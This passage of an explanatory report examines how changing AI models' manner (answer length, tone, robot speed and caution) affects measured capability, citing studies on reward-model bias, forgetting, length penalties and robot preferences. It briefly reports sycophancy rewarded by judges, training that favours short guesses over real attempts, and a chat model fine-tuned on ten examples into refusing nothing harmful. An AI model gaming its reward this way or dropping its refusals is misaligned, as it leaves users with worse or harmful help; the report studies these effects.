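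The correction had little effect on average accuracy. On RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, although AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues tested only whether the average loss was below five points, which is a loose standard. When they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. But the corrected scores still correlate with length. On RewardBench2, the correlation for AllenAI's model rose from 0.37 to 0.44. Good answers are often longer, so the ideal correlation isn't necessarily zero, but nobody knows what it should be.

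Tone affects these scores as well. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, so an assistant tuned to admit doubt would lose marks for correctness while giving the same answers. The same kind of correction removed nearly all of that penalty, but it failed on another bias, the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce the reward for agreeing with users who were wrong without also reducing it for agreeing with users who were right, or making some other trade-off.

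The mathematics experiment also offers an easy way to test a judge before changing an assistant's manner. Developers can take answers already known to be correct, rewrite them in the new manner without changing the content, and check whether the judge's verdicts change. If the verdicts change, the judge can't be used to determine whether the new version of the assistant has lost anything.

### When the format counts as failure

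Automatic tests aren't biased toward long answers, but they can still conflate manner with success by requiring the answer in a particular form. The best-known dispute about this concerns two models that have long since been replaced.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test gave the models 50 easy programming problems and told them to reply with only the code. A program sent each reply, unedited, to a website that runs code and checks the results. The March version of GPT-4 passed 52% of the problems, and the June version passed 10%.

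The June version had started wrapping its code in the marks that chat windows use to display code in a box. The marks aren't valid code, so the website rejected the whole reply. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the March version still passed 52%, while the June version passed 70%. GPT-4 had become better at solving the problems but worse at following the format. For GPT-3.5, the same correction turned a drop from 22% to 2% into a rise from 46% to 48%.

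The right figure depends on the goal. Someone who copies code out of a chat window cares about the 70%, but a company whose software runs the replies directly cares about the 10%, because the instruction about format was part of its task. Chen and colleagues therefore called the change a problem even though the code had improved. They also found a case where format made an update look better than it was. In a test where GPT-4 had to search Wikipedia through another program, its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8% after the update. In at least one of the March failures, it had found the right answer but phrased it in a form the program couldn't read.

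Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable. VentureBeat's *Not just in your head* quotes Arvind Narayanan as saying that the study "shows behavior change, not capability decrease". He and Sayash Kapoor explained in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model with a capability may or may not display it in response to a particular prompt.

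Narayanan and Kapoor's sharpest objection was to the test on prime numbers. According to *ChatGPT Ain't What It Used to Be*, the study first asked the models only about primes, and the models did far better when Narayanan and Kapoor tried other numbers. If a test contains only primes, a model can score 100% by calling every number prime, or 0% by calling every number composite, without calculating anything.

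The version of the study with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers answers part of this objection. GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June, when it called almost every number composite, so users did get worse answers. But most of the drop went together with a change of manner. In March, GPT-4 wrote an average of 638 characters, working through the divisions, while in June it wrote about four, usually just the verdict. Without an instruction to reason step by step, even the March version scored only 59.6%. The longer answers contained the work, so shortening them removed it. These scores don't show whether the June version could still have done the divisions if someone had got it to write them down.

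In the same article, the critics accepted that a change in behaviour can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. OpenAI acknowledged in July 2023 that most measures had improved but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reports.

### Lost skills and hidden skills

When a model's score falls after a change of manner, the model may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill but no longer show it. A skill the model still has may need only a different prompt or a little more training, but a lost skill has to be taught again.

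The easiest check is to ask again in a format that the assistant handled well before it was tuned. If an assistant tuned for brevity stops warning about alcohol, its developer can ask the same questions and tell it to answer at full length. Asking it to include warnings would give the answer away. If the warnings come back, the assistant still has the knowledge.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, show how easily a format effect can be mistaken for forgetting. They fine-tuned several open models to reason in Greek and compared them with the originals on 300 multiple-choice questions about common sense. All 12 fine-tuned versions were less accurate when the models reasoned at length before answering, with a deficit of 3.0 percentage points. The deficit disappeared when the models were given the same questions and asked for only a letter. The fine-tuned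 models then scored 1.7 points higher than the originals, but that is only about five answers, so it is better read as no loss than as a gain.

The new format must suit the skill, or it will hide the skill even without fine-tuning. On logic problems, an original model's score dropped to 29.6% when it was asked for only a letter, below the 33% expected from guessing, presumably because it needed to write out the steps. The original and fine-tuned models should therefore both answer in both formats. If the original model fails in a format, the fine-tuned model's failure in that format is not evidence of what fine-tuning did.

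A second check is to score the answer apart from its presentation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for a final line in a fixed form and recorded how often a model left it out. One fine-tuned version of Qwen, Alibaba's model, omitted the line in about a quarter of its answers, while the original almost never did. They then compared accuracy over all answers with accuracy over only those that had the line:

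| Subject | All answers: original → fine-tuned | Answers with the final line: original → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9% → 83.3% | 96.0% → 95.8% |
| Common sense | 82.4% → 75.8% | 82.8% → 78.8% |
| Logic | 42.6% → 37.3% | 42.7% → 39.5% |

The loss in mathematics falls from 9.6 points to 0.2, and the loss in common sense falls from 6.6 points to 4.0. The right-hand column may make a model look better than it is, because the model may omit the line most often on the questions it finds hardest, and those questions are left out. Kirouane and Petrocheilos conclude that the models never lost their common sense. That is fair about what the models know, but someone who uses the Greek version for long-form reasoning still seems to get slightly worse answers.

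The program that reads the answers can also make scoring errors. An early version of their program took the last option mentioned in a reply as the answer. If a model answered B and then explained why A, C and D were wrong, the program recorded D. On one set of questions, this error favoured the fine-tuned model by 29.8 points. Another error affected only a handful of answers but would be hard to notice in English. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so the program read a correct answer of 17.500 as 17.5 instead of 17,500.

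### What a quick recovery proves

If neither check brings the skill back, the developer can retrain the model briefly on a few examples of the old task. If the skill returns almost at once, it was probably still there. Psychologists have long made a similar distinction between what a person has stored in memory and what the person can recall at the moment.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied forgetting using invented people, so that they knew exactly which facts a model had seen. They trained a small model on the birthdays, universities, employers and other details of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

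To see whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. Relearning one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% in copies taken after the first 150 steps of the new training, and to 96% in copies taken at the end. The model had kept nearly all of the facts but had stopped producing them in reply to those questions, which the researchers call spurious forgetting.

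The other example is more alarming but weaker evidence. LLaMa-2-7B-Chat, an open model, refused every request in a standard set of harmful requests. After training on ten examples designed to make it completely obedient, it refused none. Training on ten examples of refusals then brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. The original safety training may have survived, or refusing might be simple enough that ten examples could teach it to a model that had never learned it. Ruling out the second explanation would require training a comparable model without safety training on the same ten refusals. In the experiment with invented people, the split into halves already serves as this kind of control.

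A recovery of 96% also leaves 4% unexplained, and later work suggests that part of such a remainder is real loss. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found two processes that occur when a model learns new facts. Early in training, the internal representations of all the old facts shift in the same direction, towards the new answers. They keep their positions relative to one another, but the model's output favours the new answers, so recall collapses. Meanwhile, each old fact drifts a little on its own, and these small changes build up into lasting loss. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from a small model's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

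In some cases, the model recovered without seeing the old facts again. As it finished learning the new facts, the common shift partly reversed and recall of the old ones came back, before the slow decline took over. A test in the middle of training would have suggested a severe loss of recall, and a later one only a modest loss.

However, a model's failure to recover old facts during further training is weak evidence that it has lost them. Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on facts about real products and their manufacturers. Its recall of older facts fell and did not recover, however long training continued. When they removed the single strongest direction from each change to the weights, most of the old facts returned. The model had therefore kept those facts, although further training on the new ones would not have revealed this.

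So a quick recovery, tested on examples left out of the retraining, shows that most of a skill survived. Some of it may still be missing, such as the warnings for one rarely used drug. A quick recovery also doesn't make the model any safer before it is retrained. Retraining on ten examples was enough to repair the LLaMa model that refused nothing, but until then it would help users with harmful requests.

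The developer also needs to measure the repaired version's manner again. When Palit and colleagues removed the shared direction from OLMo, the model regained old facts but lost some of the new ones, though it still did better than ordinary training at the same level of new learning. Retraining an assistant to restore its warnings could also bring back the long answers. If the warnings return only when the answers are once again four times as long, the developer has recreated the old assistant and still doesn't know whether a short answer can include the warnings.

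## Changing how much a language model writes

A request to "write less" can affect several kinds of text. The user reads the final answer, but many models first write out their reasoning, often thousands of words that the user never sees. Agents, models that do longer jobs by running commands, searching or editing files, also write notes between actions. People call all of this verbosity, but cutting one kind can hurt performance much more than cutting another.

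The reason is that a model computes as it writes. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, does a roughly fixed amount of computing for each token, and then uses that token as input for the next. A model that writes "17 × 24 = 340 + 68" can use both numbers to work out the total, whereas a model that must give the total immediately can do far less computing first. Some words, such as the divisions that GPT-4 wrote out in its long answers about prime numbers, therefore help the model reach an answer, while others only report work it has already done.

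If a model has already reasoned, its final answer mostly reports the result, but otherwise the answer may be the only place it can work through the problem. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, a guide to an earlier model that did no separate reasoning by default, advises developers to have the model outline its steps before answering. A tight word limit would cut those steps. This is less of a danger with the newest flagship models because, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, though they can in the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

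The evidence on notes between actions is mixed. OpenAI claims in its guide that a short explanation before each tool call (such as a command or search) makes GPT-5.4 more accurate and more likely to complete the task, but gives no figures. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of presenting tools to coding agents over 11,700 runs. Giving the agents a tool for recording intermediate reasoning had little effect. This result doesn't show that limiting notes is harmless, because agents without the tool may still write notes in their ordinary text.

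Losing its earlier reasoning can make an agent work less well. In March 2026, Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug made it delete reasoning again at every later turn. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

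### Word limits in Claude Code

In April, Anthropic made a different mistake while trying to shorten Claude Code's text. Its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote more than its predecessor. Anthropic says the extra text made the model better at hard problems but used more tokens. Among other measures, the company added two limits to Claude Code's system prompt: at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more detail.

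Anthropic tested the instruction for several weeks, found no regression in its evaluations, and released it with Opus 4.7 on 16 April. While investigating complaints about Claude Code, the company removed lines from the system prompt and ran a wider range of tests to see what each line did. On one of these tests, the word limits lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April.

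Anthropic says the instruction did harm "in combination with other prompt changes", even though it looks like a pure manner preference, since a bug fix is the same fix whether the agent describes it in 25 words or 60. The case is a good warning against assuming that such instructions can't affect whether a task succeeds. But it doesn't show that short notes make agents worse in general, because removing a line from a prompt measures only what that line does alongside the remaining lines. The same limits might be harmless in another prompt.

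The case also doesn't show which limit caused the drop. The 25-word limit is the more likely cause because it had no exception for tasks that needed more, but Anthropic did not report separate results for each limit. The agent may have lost space it used to work through tasks, or it may have taken the limits as a sign to do less work. The limits can't explain most of the complaints either, because Anthropic had begun investigating those in early March. Later versions of Claude Code have quite different instructions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that by July the company had removed over 80% of the system prompt for its more advanced models.

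On 4 March, by contrast, Anthropic had knowingly accepted some loss of intelligence when it lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to freeze, and Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, yet most stayed on the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the higher default and called the March change "the wrong tradeoff".

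The tests had correctly predicted a loss from the effort setting, but Anthropic had misjudged how much loss its users would accept. Better tests would have helped only with the word limits, where nobody had agreed to any loss because the tests hadn't found one.

### Settings for effort and verbosity

Effort is now a standard setting. Anthropic's developer guide, *Effort*, describes five levels, from "low" to "max", and says that lower levels save tokens but reduce capability somewhat. The guide says that effort generally affects every token in the response, but that it "barely changes" the length of Claude Fable 5.2's replies. Developers who want shorter replies from that model should ask for them in the prompt.

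OpenAI gave GPT-5.4 separate settings for effort and verbosity. According to OpenAI, lowering verbosity mostly doesn't change how the model reasons but makes its answers more concise, which can "either improve or diminish answer quality". Separate settings let the developer of the hospital's medicine assistant ask for a short answer without also asking for less thought about the dose.

A lower effort setting can also remove steps that users rely on. Anthropic warns that in long agent prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when effort is low. Someone who chose low effort to save time may not have meant to give up the check. Anthropic's *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (2026) says that many applications can cut costs without losing performance, partly by matching effort to the task. That is plausible, but developers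 have to find out which tasks can be done as well at lower effort.

### Why longer answers are often less accurate

Longer answers are often less accurate, though they should be more accurate if writing helps a model reach the answer. Borisov and colleagues summarise research from 2025 in which wordy answers tended to be less accurate and models wrote more when they were uncertain. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy commonly rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point, then falls. Wrong answers often follow longer reasoning than right ones.

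Longer answers can be less accurate on average even when length does no harm. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 500 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard ones in 5,000 tokens each and gets 50 right. If a developer limits the hard answers to 500 tokens, the model may get only 20 right. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which describes a small model for checking claims against documents, found that accuracy was highest when reasoning was of medium length, but cautions that length was not the cause, because harder claims led to longer reasoning.

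Researchers can isolate the effect of length by stopping the same piece of reasoning at different points. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They divided each piece of reasoning into steps, stopped it after each step and had the model answer 16 times from there. They then found the earliest point at which accuracy was highest and compared accuracy there with accuracy after the full reasoning.

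| Test | Reasoning tokens after the peak | Accuracy lost by the end |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| GPQA-Diamond (advanced science) | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

On MATH500, most of the later reasoning made little difference to accuracy, while on GPQA-Diamond, continuing appeared to lower it substantially. The losses are probably overstated, because picking the highest of some 30 estimates favours those that are too high by chance. If the true accuracy is 50%, an estimate from 16 answers will typically be off by about 12 points. Finding the peak also requires knowing the right answers, so no working system could stop there every time. The published stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tested did worse than stopping at the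 peak.

More reasoning can therefore help on average even though many runs go on too long. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that accuracy rose with more computing, but that stopping each run as soon as its answer was correct would have raised accuracy further.

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) looked only at reasoning that had led to correct answers on two mathematics tests. Across four models, they could remove an average of 61% to 93% of the steps, working back from the end, before the model stopped giving the right answer. In most comparisons, the first step alone was enough at least half the time, so many of these problems may have needed hardly any reasoning. On the hardest problems, they could still remove 46% to 85% of the steps.

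Reasoning may also do harm because every extra step is another chance to make a mistake. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites research by Wu and colleagues that supports this explanation and finds that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. If so, a length limit chosen for one model may not suit the next. Anthropic similarly tells developers to retest the effort levels when they move to a new model.

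### Instructions, stopping rules and training data

The simplest way to shorten a model's final answer is to ask for a shorter one. A developer can also make the software end the answer early. *Say Less, Mean Better* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026) combines both methods in a system called MinimalLM and tests it on 330 questions with three small open models. The instruction was to give a complete answer in about 200 words.

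The stopping rule uses the special token that ends an answer. At every step, the model gives each possible next token a score. As the answer grows, MinimalLM raises the score of the ending token, but only where a sentence or block of code is complete. Another language model then judged the answers:

| Method | Tokens saved | Quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | none | 8.42 |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 8.07 |
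| Stopping rule only | 19.8% | 8.22 |
| Both (MinimalLM) | 47.6% | 8.04 |
| Plain truncation | 47.6% | 6.46 |

Plain truncation did much worse than MinimalLM at the same length because truncation cuts off the end of the answer, while MinimalLM's instruction lets the model plan a short answer from the start. That instruction accounted for nearly all of MinimalLM's reduction in tokens, though its effect ranged from 17.5% fewer tokens in one model to 68.4% fewer in another.

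Even among MinimalLM's tidier answers, the judge found requested content missing from 22.9%, compared with 12.6% of the unmodified answers. The judge tended to over-report missing content, so both figures may be too high. If a model usually puts its alcohol warning in the last sentence, a stopping rule can remove the warning and still end neatly. In a separate comparison using one of the models, mathematics answers grew from 183 tokens to 260, perhaps because the model treated 200 words as a target.

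Getting a model to reason less may be harder than getting it to reason more. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026), telling agents to develop several approaches and implement the best one multiplied their reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4, with similar success. An instruction to make the smallest sufficient change, with a defined scope and stopping point, did not raise costs, but it reduced reasoning in only one model.

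Developers can instead train a model on short, correct answers. DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) did this with models that answer questions about images. Its largest model used about 30 tokens per answer and averaged 69.1% accuracy. Qwen3.5-4B, a model of similar size that reasons at length, used 1,284 tokens and averaged 70.4%.

This saving is impressive, but it can't be attributed to brevity alone, because the two models differ in much more than length. DatologyAI trained a control model on the original data. The version trained on selected data was more efficient and 14.2 points more accurate, so the selection must have improved more than length. The company found that general wordiness didn't improve accuracy, but written reasoning still helped in one of eight groups of skills at the largest model size and four of eight at a smaller one. Its short-answer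 model and Qwen3.5-4B also made different mistakes, which suggests that the short answers weren't just compressed versions of the long ones.

### Length penalties in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning often rewards only a correct final answer, which gives a model no reason to stop reasoning. Zhai and colleagues prove that under such a reward, no finite average length is best. Their proof is an idealisation, since real reasoning can make an answer worse, but it explains why developers add a penalty for length. The basic form, used with a scaling factor in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), is:

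reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × length

The weight λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each token. Suppose it is 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, and a model can solve a hard problem 60% of the time by writing 8,000 tokens. Its average reward is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. A 100-token guess that is right 5% of the time averages 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, so training favours guessing. The same problem arose with the delivery robot that scored best by not setting out.

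Penalising only correct answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer always earns 0, and a correct answer earns 1 minus the penalty but never less than 0.5. The long attempt now averages 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and the guess about 0.05, so training favours the long attempt.

The minimum reward for a correct answer also limits how much success the model can trade for brevity. Call this minimum f, and let p be the highest success rate the model could reach. A policy that succeeds at rate p earns at least f × p. Each correct answer earns at most 1, so no policy can earn more than its own success rate. The policy with the highest reward must therefore succeed at least f × p of the time. On the hard problem, where p is 60%, success could still fall to 30% with f = 0.5, but only to 54% with f = 0.9. Training may not find the best policy, but the reward no longer favours one that gives up on the problem.

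Penalising wrong answers for their length causes a further problem in a common kind of reinforcement learning, which compares several attempts at the same question and reinforces those that score above average. If every attempt is wrong, the shortest scores highest, so the model learns to give short wrong answers. If the penalty applies only to correct answers, these attempts all score the same and none is reinforced.

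The minimum reward also matters in practice. *ExpThink* (2026) tested giving long correct answers a reward of 0, the same as wrong ones. The model learned to give very short, mostly wrong answers, and its accuracy fell to 7.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition and 43.6% on MATH-500. When long correct answers earned 0.7, the model scored two to seven points higher on most tests than with the paper's preferred setting, but its responses were over 50% longer.

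Other designs vary the penalty by question or by step. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) bases its length reward on how much the correct answers to a question vary in length and on how many attempts were correct, so it mainly shortens answers to easy questions. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that giving every step the same penalty badly hurt performance on hard mathematics. Its method penalises some steps more than others. It reached an average accuracy of 53.4% with 3,486 tokens, while spreading the total penalty evenly reached the same accuracy with 4,676.

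A penalty also works better when the model can already give short correct answers. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, the basic penalty made a small model accurate and brief when researchers applied it after long pretraining, but made training fail when they applied it to an earlier version of the same model.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) gradually weakened its length penalty and found that answers kept getting longer, while performance first improved and then levelled off. On that plateau, a somewhat stronger penalty shortens answers with little loss of performance. *DLER* (2025) found less benefit in refining the penalty. Once the rest of the training method had been improved, changing the penalty only traded accuracy against length. Cutting off attempts at a fixed length during training did about as well as more complicated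 rules. Truncation is much less harmful here than in the MinimalLM comparison, probably because the model can learn to finish within the limit.

The developer also has to decide whether the penalty should apply to the model's reasoning, its final answer, or both. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained a model without a length penalty and found that its final answers grew rapidly while its reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers blame a reward that favoured longer responses, as many automatic judges do. A penalty on reasoning would not have addressed the growth in final answers.

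### What length penalties do to wording

A length penalty can change how a model writes as well as what it discloses in its reasoning. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had a longer and a shorter correct wording, such as a sentence with or without an optional "that". They varied the length penalty and checked which wording the model preferred.

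In some runs, they also used a KL penalty, which lowers the reward when the model's word choices drift from the original model's. Without it, even the smallest length penalty made the model drop the optional "that" over 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on, whereas people use both forms depending on context. With the KL penalty, the shift was more gradual.

The model also began to leave out "that" after "sure" and "so", though neither construction had appeared in training. The habit spread to only one of four less closely related constructions, and only without the KL penalty. The model still succeeded at its task, since both wordings were correct. A score for success would not have revealed the change, and a score for length would have improved.

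Clark and colleagues suspect that similar pressure has made recent AI writing harder to read. All nine recent models they studied used more unusual word combinations than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. Earlier research links both features to reading difficulty. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a small model's grammar, but not that one caused these features in the large models, whose training the researchers could not observe. The trend isn't inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons.

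## Changing a robot's speed, caution and distance from people

A robot can speed up and still make the same movements along the same path, whereas a language model that writes less may also compute less. This makes speed a good candidate for adjusting separately from task success, and it has produced the clearest success so far. Distance and caution are harder to separate because changing them usually changes the path, and sometimes whether the robot moves at all.

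### Changing speed by retiming demonstrations

Vision-language-action models learn by imitating demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers a robot arm remotely, so they also copy that person's speed. *TempoVLA* (Jing, Nie and colleagues, 2026) makes the speed adjustable. Each action from such a model is a small movement for the arm to make within a fixed time step, so larger movements take the arm along the same path in fewer steps.

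The method first cuts each demonstration into segments that each contain one kind of motion. A new segment starts when the arm switches between moving and turning, when it reverses direction, or when the gripper opens or closes. The method then merges actions within a segment to speed the arm up, or splits them to slow it down. For 1.5 times the normal speed, it takes three actions at a time, adds up their movements and divides the total into two equal steps. Movements of 8, 10 and 12 mm become two movements of 15 mm, so the hand still travels 30 mm. For 0.75 times the normal speed, it turns three actions into four.

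The model then trains on the retimed demonstrations with the speed as an extra input. The simplest way to supply the speed is to put a phrase before the instruction, such as "Perform the task at 1.5x speed." Jing and colleagues also tried two ways of feeding the speed directly into the network, and average success differed by only 0.3 percentage points. They started from π0.5, which, without preference training, mostly ignored written motion preferences in LIBERO-PeRM's tests. Written requests for speed can therefore work well once the model has trained on demonstrations labelled with their speed.

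When Jing and colleagues replayed the retimed demonstrations in a simulator without a model, success fell from 97.6% at the original speed to 81.6% at 1.5× and 67.5% at 2×. Models trained on these demonstrations did much better, probably because a model, unlike a replay, gets new camera images as it works and can correct a near miss.

A model trained on four speeds between 0.75× and 1.5× succeeded in 96.5% to 97.0% of simulated runs, depending on the speed. A model trained only at normal speed succeeded in 96.7%, so adjustable speed had no visible cost on average. Another version trained on seven speeds:

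| Requested speed | Success | Speed achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 95.0% | 0.52× |
| 0.75× | 96.3% | 0.76× |
| 1× | 96.9% | 1× |
| 1.25× | 97.4% | 1.19× |
| 1.5× | 97.3% | 1.37× |
| 1.75× | 95.6% | 1.46× |
| 2× | 89.4% | 1.58× |

An owner who sets the floor for success at 95% can choose any speed from about half to almost one and a half times normal. Success was highest slightly above normal speed. Jing and colleagues think this is because human demonstrators pause and hesitate, and merging actions removes some of that.

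The adjustable versions may be worse at long tasks, which the averages don't show. At normal speed, the seven-speed version did about 2.5 points better than the single-speed model on two of the four groups of tasks, but on the group with the longest tasks it succeeded 91.8% of the time, compared with 95.8% for the single-speed model. The other two adjustable versions also did worse on the long tasks, at 92.8% and 94.8%. Jing and colleagues trained each version only once, so this may be chance, but a buyer who needs a robot for long jobs should check.

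They also tested a real arm on five tasks, with ten trials for each task and speed. At normal speed, the adjustable model succeeded in 44 of 50 trials (88%) and the single-speed model in 40 (80%), a difference that could easily be luck. The best result, 96%, came from varying the speed within a task. GPT-4o used camera images to choose a speed for each short stretch of movement, faster through open space and slower when the gripper had to grasp or place something. The arm worked 1.21 times as fast as normal on average, but waiting for each of GPT-4o's choices took up some of the time saved.

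A robot that uses one speed for a whole task has to move slowly enough for the most delicate step, even though it could move much faster while its arm crosses an empty table.

### Why the slack in speed runs out

To find the limits, Jing and colleagues trained another version on speeds from 0.25× to 4×. When asked for 4×, it succeeded in only 34.3% of runs, and the arm moved 1.63 times as fast as normal. The actual speed stayed at about 1.6× for every request from 2× upwards.

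The model sends each movement to a low-level controller, a separate program that works out how hard each joint should push. The arm's mass and the limited strength of its motors restrict how far it can travel in one time step. The movement in a step differed from the requested one by 3.8 cm at normal speed and by 14.6 cm at 4× speed. At 4×, the next command arrives before the arm has finished the last one, and the gripper may overshoot the object or knock it over.

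Jing and colleagues left the controller unchanged and suggest adjusting it together with the model. That would probably raise the limit, but the motors would still impose one, as the capped joints did in the example with two sliding joints.

Very slow movement also causes failures, with success falling to 75.8% at 0.25× speed. Each step was so small that the arm could keep moving around an object without ever grasping it, and allowing more time didn't solve the problem. Turning down the speed is therefore not enough to make a robot more careful.

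### Teaching preferences by demonstration

Simple arithmetic can turn a normal demonstration into a fast one, but the model needs new demonstrations to learn to keep away from a stove. Li and colleagues used a motion planner to generate these demonstrations for LIBERO-PeRM's 37 preferences, then fine-tuned π0.5 with low-rank adapters.

When trained on these demonstrations alone, the model nearly always followed the preference in successful runs. It succeeded in 85.0% of runs with a preference, and its preference satisfaction, which counts failed runs as zero, was 82.5%.

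A household robot also has to work when nobody states a preference. Li and colleagues tested whether a model keeps this ability better when it learns ordinary tasks first and preferences afterwards, or when it learns both together. When the instruction included no preference, the model succeeded in 52.3% of runs after sequential training and 91.0% after mixed training. π0.5 had succeeded in 97.6% of runs in the tests without preference training, so even mixed training may have slightly reduced the model's skill at ordinary tasks.

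Sequential training probably did so badly because its second stage contained only demonstrations with preferences, which did nothing to maintain the ordinary behaviour. Li and colleagues did not try briefly retraining the model on ordinary tasks, which might have shown that it still had the skill.

With motion preferences, such as moving higher or keeping away from an object, the model completed the task only 66.9% of the time after mixed training, compared with 90.0% after preference-only training. The mixed model's satisfaction score was 66.1%, which means that it followed the preference almost every time it completed the task.

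A developer could easily have missed this drop by looking only at success over all preferences, which was 84.6% after mixed training, almost the same as before. Success with skill preferences, such as picking up a mug by its handle, rose from 78.9% to 89.3% and offset the drop. Li and colleagues don't explain why success rose for one kind of preference and fell for the other. They repeated each test ten times but did not repeat the training, so some of the difference may be due to chance variation between training runs.

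Mixed training also made the model better at following indirect requests. In one test, the model was told that the mug had just come out of the microwave and was too hot to touch, with no mention of the handle. The success rate on such prompts was 44.0% after preference-only training and 72.8% after mixed training.

### Why matched examples help

In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the content of the training data while keeping the amount comparable. Spreading the demonstrations over five room layouts worked better than recording more of them in two layouts. Adding demonstrations of tasks without a preference, in the same layouts as those with preferences, also helped.

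If every demonstration in a certain kitchen keeps away from the stove, the model can learn to take the wide path whenever it is in that kitchen, ignoring the words "keep away from the stove". If the training data also includes the same task in the same kitchen without the preference, and the arm takes the direct path, the model has to use the words to choose between the paths. Li and colleagues similarly explain that such data helps to separate the preference from the layout.

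TempoVLA's training data has this property automatically, because the same demonstration appears at several speeds and the scene doesn't indicate which speed to use. This may be partly why speed is so much easier to adjust than the other motion preferences.

The learned preferences did not carry over well to new places. When Li and colleagues tested the preference-only model on the same tasks and preferences in unfamiliar layouts, success fell from 85.0% to 37.5% and preference satisfaction from 82.5% to 28.4%. Most of the drop in satisfaction came from failed tasks, though the successful runs also followed the preference less closely. A robot trained this way in one hospital ward might need new demonstrations to work in another.

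### Combining preferences, and conflicts with the task

People often have more than one preference. After learning two preferences separately, Li and colleagues' model completed the task and satisfied both preferences in 25.0% of runs. A model that had learned the first preference alone and the two together never satisfied the second when asked for it alone, though it completed the task in 37.5% of runs.

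They also gave instructions in which the preference was incompatible with the task. Their scoring prioritizes the task, so the right response was to do the task and ignore the preference. The model did that in 33.3% of runs, followed the preference and failed the task in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. These percentages could come from as few as 24 runs, so the order of the three outcomes means little. But the model clearly had no reliable rule for which instruction took priority.

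Doing neither may be the worst of the three outcomes, since nobody gets what they asked for. The null-space formula for redundant arms sets the order of priority mathematically. A fine-tuned model has to learn that order, and demonstrations in which the task and the preference are compatible contain no examples of how to choose between them. Developers could add such examples, or have other software check for a conflict before the robot starts. LIBERO-PeRM doesn't test whether a robot can notice a conflict or ask the user what to do.

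The model performed better when two preferences conflicted. It completed the task in 66.0% of these runs, compared with 73.0% without the conflict, and showed no strong tendency to favour either preference.

### Keeping a distance from people

*HARP-Bench* (Zhou, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tests how simulated robot arms work around people. Animated people reach for objects, finish part of the job or work nearby while the robot carries out one of 37 tasks. A run counts as a success only if the robot completes the task without touching the person. The benchmark also records collisions, the closest distance between robot and person in each run, and the share of time the robot spends within 10 cm of the person.

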